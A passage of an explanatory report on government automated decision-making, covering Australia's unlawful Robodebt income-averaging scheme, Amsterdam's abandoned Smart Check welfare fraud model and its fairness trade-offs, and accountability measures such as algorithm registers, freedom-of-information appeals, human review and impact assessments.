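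Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her income across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these rates are made up). Someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$50, so the software treats A$450 of each payment as overpaid. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. If she doesn't reply, a 10 per cent recovery fee raises it to A$6,435.

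The example assumes the tax records show her as employed all year. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, describes a real case. Ms H had left her job in November 2010, but the records showed her working there until the following June, and the system billed her A$5,874.53. Officials wanted payslips from a business that had changed owners several times. One compliance officer wrongly decided she had worked there all year, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. The debt was eventually cut to zero.

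Accurate employment dates would not have protected people whose pay varied within a job. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefit only when he had no shifts. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, but he did not realise that the system would average it. He received a debt of A$3,777.43, which also fell to zero once he supplied more detail.

Averaging is accurate for someone on a steady salary. But Peter Whiteford, an academic who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He warned about the method in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

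The department had compared benefit records with employers' figures since 2004 and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, often by asking the employer. Under Robodebt the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. It could do so many because it stopped asking employers and left people to prove what they had earned, sometimes six years earlier, though the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for only two years.

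### The advice that Cabinet did not see

In December 2014, in-house government lawyers advised that averaging people's income was inconsistent with the law, which required officials to use the income a person had actually received each fortnight. Kyrou (2024) notes in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the government went ahead without changing the law. The lawyers could give this advice without inspecting any software, because they only had to know that officials planned to average income.

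The advice came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

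### What the Ombudsman examined

By January 2017 the press had run many stories about false debts, and Australia's national ombudsman, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, had received 241 complaints about the scheme in three months. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, opened an investigation. Human Services paused the system to improve it.

Glenn's staff visited the department, talked to welfare groups and followed up individual complaints. They studied the accuracy of the debts, the recovery fee, the letters, the website, staff training and project planning. The report says it does not comment on the policy rationale for the scheme.

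Glenn was satisfied that the debts were correct "based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made the decision. The false debt of the woman with A$26,000 meets this standard, because the software divides her income and applies the benefit rates correctly. Glenn did recognise that missing information could change the size of a debt, and his report includes cases where it had.

He also rejected press claims that the system had an error rate of 20 per cent. That was the share of people who had explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt, and it was about the same under the old manual process. But the comparison is of little use for judging the other 80 per cent of cases. Staff had often checked those with an employer under the old process, while under the new one they included people like Ms H, whose debt came from an average she had not yet managed to disprove.

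When Glenn asked how many debts were likely to be too high, the department said it had done no modelling. He suggested testing a sizeable sample, including people who had never answered the first letter. This was probably the most useful idea in the report, because the test would have shown how often averaging produced a wrong debt.

The department accepted all eight of his formal recommendations, which mostly concerned how it ran the system. He said it should write clearer letters, warn people that it might average their income, help them gather evidence and give more support to vulnerable people. He also wanted a full evaluation before any expansion.

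### What the Ombudsman was not told

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response to the Ombudsman, then made statements she knew were misleading when his office asked again. According to the Royal Commission, the department then supplied the advice but claimed that officials had since changed how the scheme would use averaging, so the old objection no longer applied. The department withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that they had been asked about essentially the same scheme. It also supplied legal advice from 2017, which the Royal Commission considered wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

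Louise Macleod, a senior assistant ombudsman at the time, first saw some of the missing documents when she gave evidence to the Royal Commission. She said the office would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if it had had that legal advice, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Iain Anderson, by then the Ombudsman, called the withholding of the documents "extremely disappointing".

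The Ombudsman's staff had doubts even without those documents, so the deception does not fully explain the report. The Canberra Times reports that Macleod tried unsuccessfully to persuade Glenn to include their concerns about averaging. Questions about the scheme's legality appeared in a draft but not in the published version.

Glenn told the Royal Commission that he "couldn't make a clear determination one way or the other about legality". His team was worried but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", according to The New Daily (2023), and the department argued strongly for its system. The New Daily also reports that he conceded he should have referred the matter to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions.

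I have some sympathy with Glenn. The department had given him a plausible reason to disregard the old advice, and an ombudsman who wrongly declares a scheme illegal does real damage. But he could have written that the scheme's legality was in doubt and that his office had been unable to settle the question. The Royal Commission thought he should at least have published the draft text.

### How a report on running the scheme helped to protect it

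The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times. Because the report was unclear and avoided the legal question, it gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" and helped its supporters deflect criticism from welfare groups, journalists and political opponents. The government used the report to defend the scheme.

Readers could easily take Glenn's silence for approval. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that he "determined" that the system was operating consistently with legislative requirements, although Glenn says he was not able to decide this.

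Human Services resumed averaging in August 2017. According to The New Daily (2024), the public service commissioner later found that the department's secretary had caused this when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. This was probably true, since the department had begun improving its letters and website while Glenn was still investigating. The changes were real, so this was not decoupling, but the department could follow all eight recommendations and still go on averaging. One of the improvements was a clearer explanation of the averaging.

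Better letters must have helped some people. If the woman in the example had known her income would be averaged, she might have entered her earnings for each fortnight and avoided the debt. Nobody can show that the scheme would have ended sooner without Glenn's report, and a department willing to mislead the Ombudsman might have kept going anyway. Still, the Royal Commission's judgment seems right to me. In early 2017 the government was under heavy pressure to explain the debts, and the report let it answer with a list of improvements.

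### Hundreds of unpublished rulings

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. At the first level, the tribunal heard cases in private, without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Kyrou, a federal judge, says that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned the legal basis for using averages. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

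One of the most important rulings came in March 2017, a month before Glenn's report. Tribunal member Professor Carney first sent the department questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law, and told The Canberra Times that it had been "a simple issue".

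The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where both sides appear and the tribunal usually publishes its decisions. Its lawyers saw no grounds to appeal Carney's ruling, but the department did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases, even though its duties in litigation required it to. In May 2018 someone recommended against challenging another ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Nobody told the department's secretary about the adverse decisions. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

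Each successful appeal therefore cancelled only one person's debt. The department justified leaving the other debts in place by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging. That would have been a good reason to seek a ruling from a higher level, but the department avoided doing so.

### The court case and the cost

In February 2019 a legal aid service in Victoria announced a challenge in the Federal Court, where the department could not keep the argument private. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government agreed to court orders declaring a debt based on averaging unlawful, and it stopped raising debts on that basis alone. Its lawyers had given much the same advice almost five years earlier.

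The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Independent says it affected more than 440,000 people, which may include people who received a demand but never paid. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare* reports that the Royal Commission found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

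The government settled a class action in 2020, agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation, refund what people had paid and drop the remaining demands. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

Press reports put the total at about A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that was debts the government cancelled or refunded. The two compensation payments add up to A$587 million, or about A$1,300 per person if 440,000 people shared it equally.

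Few officials faced serious consequences. The anti-corruption commission found that the general manager and the deputy secretary had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people it investigated. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to the commission could not be used in a criminal trial.

### Reforms after the Royal Commission

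The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, 56 of them numbered. The Australian Government accepted the 56 numbered ones, some only in principle. Its response gives the total as 56, leaving out the final recommendation, which is to reduce the secrecy of Cabinet documents.

The Royal Commission recommended that any department asking Cabinet for money be required to state whether its proposal needs a change in the law, and to attach any legal advice on that question. If officials had followed it, this rule would have shown ministers the lawyers' objection in 2015. The Commission also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a log of the office's dealings with any department it investigates. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has since carried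 out the recommendations on the budget process and on responses to the Ombudsman.

Australia also replaced the tribunal. Under the bill that Kyrou described in March 2024, the new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The tribunal can order a department to attend a hearing. A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue, and most tribunal members must consider the panel's decision in similar cases. The bill also revived an expert council on administrative law, which had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget.

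Kyrou thinks that with these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle the case. The department would have found this harder with hundreds of cases, especially once the president had reported the pattern to ministers.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, departments would tell people in plain language when they use automation, offer a clear way to have decisions reviewed, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing the rules would have helped Robodebt's critics prove what the department was doing, although Whiteford and Carney identified the flaw without seeing the code. In March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a framework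 in law.

The Royal Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Its recommendation lists technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use as matters for the body to examine, but not whether a system is lawful. Auditors who kept to that list could repeat much of Glenn's investigation, including its main omission, the question of lawfulness.

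## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

The Dutch tax office and the Australian government deployed their systems with little testing. Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias, corrected much of the bias it found and then tried the model on real applicants. A different bias appeared in that trial, and the model did no better than caseworkers. The city abandoned Smart Check in November 2023.

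The fullest account comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model, but privacy law stopped it from handing over applicants' records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this meant trusting the city's figures. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

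### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to a city policy adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's copy of an MIT Technology Review article.

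Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city mainly wanted to keep them out of debt, rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible.

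Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates each input's contribution to the score separately and then adds them up. Staff could therefore see what raised a score, unlike the officials who reviewed Dutch childcare applications. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier welfare claims and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, because a postcode can be a clue to someone's ethnic background. If an application scored above 0.56, the model marked it for investigation.

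The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could reproduce that bias. The training data also differed greatly from the ordinary flow of cases, since more than half of the past cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. The city admitted that its staff had applied this label subjectively.

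The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the risks to privacy and human rights and drew on the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework, according to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public algorithm register. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) notes that the city had written its own Fairness Handbook in 2022. The city put the cost of Smart Check at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

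### The first bias test

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For each group, the city calculated the share of all applicants whom the model had wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on everyone.

People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The model had no data on nationality or gender, just as the IRS's software had none on race.

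The city also tested its caseworkers, which few offices do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, each group counts as having 50 people who needed investigation. The people who didn't need investigation get the reverse weights, 0.83 in the Western group and 1.25 in the non-Western group. The model is then less likely to associate inputs that are common in the non-Western group with a need for investigation.

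After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that this gap widened after the reweighting. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

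Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He wrote that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each subdivision leaves fewer people to test, so such biases are hard to find.

### Why a model cannot be fair by every measure

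Amsterdam equalised wrongful flags across groups, but it could instead have tried to flag the same share of every group. These goals conflict when a larger share of one group's applications needs investigation. The following figures are made up.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications that need investigation | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
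| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| All flagged | 160 | 240 |

The model wrongly flags 8 per cent of each group, so it passes Amsterdam's test. But in total it flags 16 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B.

To flag 24 per cent of applications in both groups, the city would have to flag another 80 in group A. Only 20 of the unflagged applications there need investigation, so at least 60 of the new flags would be wrong. The city could instead flag 80 fewer applications in group B. To keep the number of wrongful flags equal, it would have to remove 80 correct flags. The model would then catch 80 of the 200 applications that need investigation in group B, compared with 80 of 100 in group A. The city can equalise both wrongful flags and overall flags only by missing far more of the applications that need investigation in one group.

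The table also shows a third kind of unfairness. Half of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with one third in group B, so an investigator has less reason to trust a flag on someone in group A.

Lighthouse published figures for the original model that show the same tension:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
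| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against foreigners, but the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens. The city rejected the last measure because it thought the measure captured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the harm to vulnerable groups. After reweighting, the gap in wrongful flags narrowed, but the gap on the last measure grew.

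Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A model that made fewer mistakes in every group could narrow several gaps at once. A model that made no mistakes would wrongly flag no one, though it would still flag more people in group B. All of these measures also depend on investigators' judgement of who needed investigation. If investigators judged foreigners more harshly, that would explain some of the apparent difference between the groups.

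### The live pilot

For a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation.

The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners. The city had built it to send fewer people to investigators, but it sent more. Its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' had been.

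Accounts differ on how direct that comparison was. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison is with caseworkers' results on earlier applications, which is weaker evidence.

The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained on data in which more than half of the cases needed investigation, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

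Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, a gap of 22 per cent. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear in about one pilot in nine. If the percentage gap were the same but there were more wrongful flags, chance would be a less likely explanation. A good result would be subject to the same uncertainty, so a pilot of this size could not have proved that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

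### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city's elected council that he had decided to stop the project. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The council had never voted on Smart Check, and its members heard about it only in March 2023, after years of development.

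The city's register entry now lists the model as out of use. But in September 2025 it still included claims from before the pilot, including that the model could determine better than staff which applications to investigate. Readers of the register would not learn why the city stopped.

Testing arguably worked in this case. The city spent about half a million euros, found that its model was poor and dropped it before it could affect tens of thousands of people. In the childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, the tax office used its model for years. Amsterdam's pilot did, however, burden the applicants whom investigators examined needlessly.

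Critics draw the opposite lesson, that no amount of testing can make such a model acceptable. De Zwart said the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on what was still a bad idea. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents this view as one side of an unresolved disagreement.

The pilot supports the first reading better, but only for live testing. Deloitte and the city's own reviewers had approved the model, and it had passed the bias test after reweighting, so an auditor who stopped there would have approved it too. The failure of one model with unrepresentative training data and a badly set threshold doesn't prove that every such model will fail. The second reading needs an argument about the model's purpose, and welfare recipients had made one before the pilot began.

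### The welfare recipients' objection

Amsterdam's Participation Council has 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. In response to its criticism, the city removed age as an input and reduced the total number of inputs.

These changes did not persuade the members. In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

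Arithmetic supports the complaint about proportion. Out of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. A model that correctly cleared 90 per cent of the other 970 would still flag 97 of them, more than three times the number of fraudulent applications. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, so more than 30 applications might deserve a check.

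A more accurate model would have wrongly flagged fewer people, but it would still have scored everyone who asked the city for help. In Mökander and Schroeder's terms, this is a harm of success. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

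De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would have agreed, because he thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Even if he was right about the emotion, the group's view of the system could still have been correct. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later called the group's input "valuable" and mentioned that the city had discontinued the algorithm, but did not say that the group had asked for this.

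Better procedures might not have changed the members' minds. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of benefit recipients, which found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

### The officials' reply

People who worked on Smart Check point out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, called stopping the pilot "a bit like no decision". Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter the mayor and aldermen sent to the city's audit office that October, had made a similar argument about algorithms in general. It said that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce it.

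This is a good reply to anyone who would reject Smart Check only because it was biased, but it does not address all of the Participation Council's objections, which included how caseworkers treated people. When asked about discrimination in the existing system, van der Vliet said the council's members had always complained about it.

The audit office had urged the mayor and aldermen to make decisions about algorithmic fairness themselves, and to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. They accepted both recommendations and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to them for approval.

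The city has been slower to examine its caseworkers, and by June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. In a 2024 draft letter to the elected council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink conceded that the city could not prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. He planned a trial of random checks alongside those that staff start on suspicion. If the random checks found errors equally often among men and women, for example, but staff still picked out women more often, the city would have evidence that the caseworkers' suspicions were biased.

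## Legal powers and public checks that can supplement audits

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam could ask the city to abandon its fraud model but could not force it to. Courts and parliaments can stop such a system, and the law can give individuals rights against it. Governments have already tried registers, appeals, human review, impact assessments and court challenges, but most ideas for checking a system's goal are still proposals.

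### Registers of algorithms

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems an office uses and what they are for. Dutch public bodies have been adding entries to a national register since early 2023. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. Public bodies had classed 41 of these as high-risk AI and another 653 as "impactful algorithms".

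Amsterdam had 69 entries in the Dutch algorithm register, but Maastricht was one of about 145 municipalities, out of 342, that had none. Coverage had improved since the summer of 2025, when the register reached 1,000 entries. At that point, more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. These figures come from a statement by the Dutch data protection authority in Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*.

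If a municipality has no entries in the register, a reader cannot tell whether it uses no algorithms or has not reported them. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5 per cent of central government's AI systems were in the register. This figure also needs careful interpretation because the rules do not require every system to be registered, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) points out.

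The data protection authority wants a legal duty to register algorithms, as does the digital rights group Bits of Freedom in its *AVG Onderzoek* (2025). A director of the Dutch municipalities' association opposes one, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*. The cabinet conceded in August 2025 that progress was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). No Dutch national act defines an automated administrative decision, according to *Netherlands* (2026), so a registration law would first have to define what it covers.

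The register can also only serve as a check if people read it. In the 2022–23 session, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the register had about 400 visitors a week. A few journalists among them could make a difference, but nobody has a duty to read the entries or act on them.

Since 2024, British government policy has required central departments to publish records in a register based on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. No statute requires this, and in 2025 members of parliament complained that departments had published few records. The Public Law Project, a charity, keeps its own list. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) uses that list to report that government has used at least 55 automated systems, many of them poorly understood.

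### The British tax authority's letters

People can also request information that a public body has not published. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, whose business specialises in tax relief for research and development, wrote to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. He asked how the team that checks claims for this relief used large language models, how accurate the results were and how HMRC kept companies' secrets safe.

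HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could harm tax collection. It gave the same answer after an internal review. Elsbury then complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, and HMRC now refused to confirm or deny whether it held the information. The Commissioner sided with HMRC, reasoning that uncertainty deters fraudsters.

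Elsbury appealed and won. The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) sets out what a public body has to show in such a case: which interest disclosure would harm, how disclosure would cause real harm, and how likely that harm is. HMRC had made assertions but provided no evidence. The panel also called HMRC's change of position "untenable", because HMRC had twice confirmed that it held the information.

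The panel thought secrecy might itself do harm, because some companies that suspect a chatbot is rejecting their claims may stop claiming relief they are entitled to. But the evidence that HMRC was using AI was thin. Elsbury pointed to American spellings, long dashes and letters that did not fit the facts of a claim, all of which a hurried official could also produce. The panel accepted this evidence partly because nobody challenged it, as the Commissioner did not attend the hearing.

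The ruling gave HMRC 35 working days to state whether it held each requested item, and HMRC could then either supply the item or refuse again with legal grounds. Ropes & Gray's *When Tax Meets Automation* overstates the order by describing it as requiring HMRC to disclose information about its use of AI. It took Elsbury almost 20 months to get this ruling. The tribunal could consider only whether the Commissioner had handled the request correctly, not whether any use of AI was lawful or accurate.

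### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

HMRC's concern is reasonable for some kinds of information. Suppose a tax office examines every trader whose van costs exceed 30 per cent of income. If it publishes that figure, dishonest traders will claim 29 per cent. But a cheat would learn very little if the office revealed that it uses a risk model, what kinds of data the model uses and how often it wrongly selects people in each trade. The office could also safely publish some indicators, such as the interest a bank reports, because taxpayers cannot easily change them.

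Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a paper for a committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, similarly argues that the law should specify how HMRC decides which taxpayers are risky. He accepts that security may justify withholding some of the detail. Bits of Freedom is not convinced that security justifies municipalities keeping their impact assessments secret.

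The objection is much weaker for software that only calculates a tax, because the statute is already public and a cheat gains almost nothing from seeing the code. France's tax authority published the source code of its income tax calculator in 2016, so anyone can compare it with the law. But according to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021), the authority held back part of the program for security reasons, so outsiders could not reproduce the full calculation. The three researchers later obtained access and rebuilt the system.

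The French code would have helped the electrician check her bill but not find out why an examiner had opened her file, because a published calculator does not show how the office chooses whom to examine.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Nathwani divides HMRC's powers into mechanical ones and ones that need judgement. Penalties for late tax returns are mechanical. Under the rules he describes, the penalty is £100, plus £10 a day for up to 90 days once the return is three months late. The penalty for a return that is three months and 30 days late is therefore £400, which the taxpayer can check. HMRC needs judgement to decide whether to open an enquiry into a return, and how far to reduce some penalties to reflect the "quality" of what a taxpayer has disclosed. Nathwani argues that if a machine-learning model makes these decisions, it replaces the official as the main decision-maker.

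According to Ropes & Gray, a 2020 British statute allows HMRC to use computers for work that legislation assigns to its officers, although tribunals and courts are still working out what that means. Nathwani wants parliament to expressly authorise AI and to list the circumstances in which HMRC may not use it.

He also proposes that HMRC tell taxpayers when AI contributes to a decision that directly affects them, and explain the result in their case. If HMRC told the electrician that her van costs were high for her trade and income, she could send in her mileage records. A general statement that a model considers expenses would not help her much. HMRC would also have to explain how it built and tested the system, and audit it every year.

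The reasons given for a decision are useful only if they are the real ones. Nathwani notes that when a model is too complex to interpret, an official who explains its decision is reconstructing the logic afterwards and may get it wrong. A strict right to reasons would therefore limit which models a tax office could use. Amsterdam's explainable model could have met such a requirement.

These are all proposals. Nathwani points out that the government's existing AI codes and standards are not binding and give taxpayers no enforceable rights. He would put the safeguards in either a statute or an HMRC charter, and expects ministers to prefer the charter.

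British taxpayers can appeal to a tribunal against an assessment and most penalties, but not against HMRC's decision to open an enquiry. They can only ask the tribunal to order HMRC to close the enquiry. If an examiner spends months on the electrician's return and finds nothing wrong, she has no tax decision to appeal, even if the model selected her return for a bad reason.

An appeal also does little for other people in the same position, as Australia's averaged welfare debts showed before the country reformed its tribunal.

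### Officials who check the computer's advice

Many rules for government AI require a person to review what the software recommends. Such review works only if the reviewer notices mistakes and can act on them. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested how people respond to such advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made an imaginary personnel decision. They received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it.

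People did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the three experiments. The second experiment also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, and participants were more likely to follow advice that did, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This bias did not appear in the third experiment, in which the participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

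The results count against the idea that officials automatically defer to computers. They do not show that officials are good at catching a computer's mistakes, because people may miss an expert's mistakes just as often. The participants also had no backlog of cases and no manager asking why they had overruled the software, whereas a reviewer in the Dutch benefits office had a queue of files and a score that came without reasons.

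Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green concludes from earlier research that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. The requirement can then make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a faulty tool because it trusts a safeguard that doesn't work. If the tool harms someone, the agency can blame the official who approved the result.

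Green would keep people involved in these decisions, but he would require an agency to show evidence that the tool suits the task and that its staff can oversee it as planned. A tax office, for example, could slip 100 returns with known mistakes in the model's advice into examiners' ordinary work. If the examiners corrected only 20 of the mistakes, the office could not count their review as much of a safeguard.

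Regulators have begun to address how officials review such advice. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, according to NL Digital Government. An office that follows the guidance could still fail the test with the 100 returns, so it needs to run the test as well.

### Impact assessments before use

An impact assessment makes officials consider a system's effects while they can still change it easily. Canada has required one for many federal systems since 2020, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department answers a questionnaire about the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

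The level determines the department's duties. A system with minor, reversible effects can make decisions without direct human involvement. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for outside review and for explaining decisions, and the department has to publish its results.

This gives the assessment practical consequences, which many such documents lack. But departments score themselves, and the safeguards they report can lower the score enough to move a system down a level, so they have some reason to describe those safeguards generously. The directive also covers only systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so most of the 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register don't need a published assessment.

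The Netherlands has a similar document for human rights, which the government updated in February 2026, but few offices seem to use it. The data protection authority found that organisations had assessed the effects on fundamental rights for only 5 per cent of the algorithms in the register. Bits of Freedom found that municipalities' assessments were sometimes missing or too limited.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose that British law require an assessment before government buys an automated system or while it is designing one. An earlier check would be valuable because people often learn that such a system has affected them only after something goes wrong. Amsterdam's experience suggests that early assessment has limits, since the city assessed Smart Check thoroughly but learned only from the live pilot that the model did not work.

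### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

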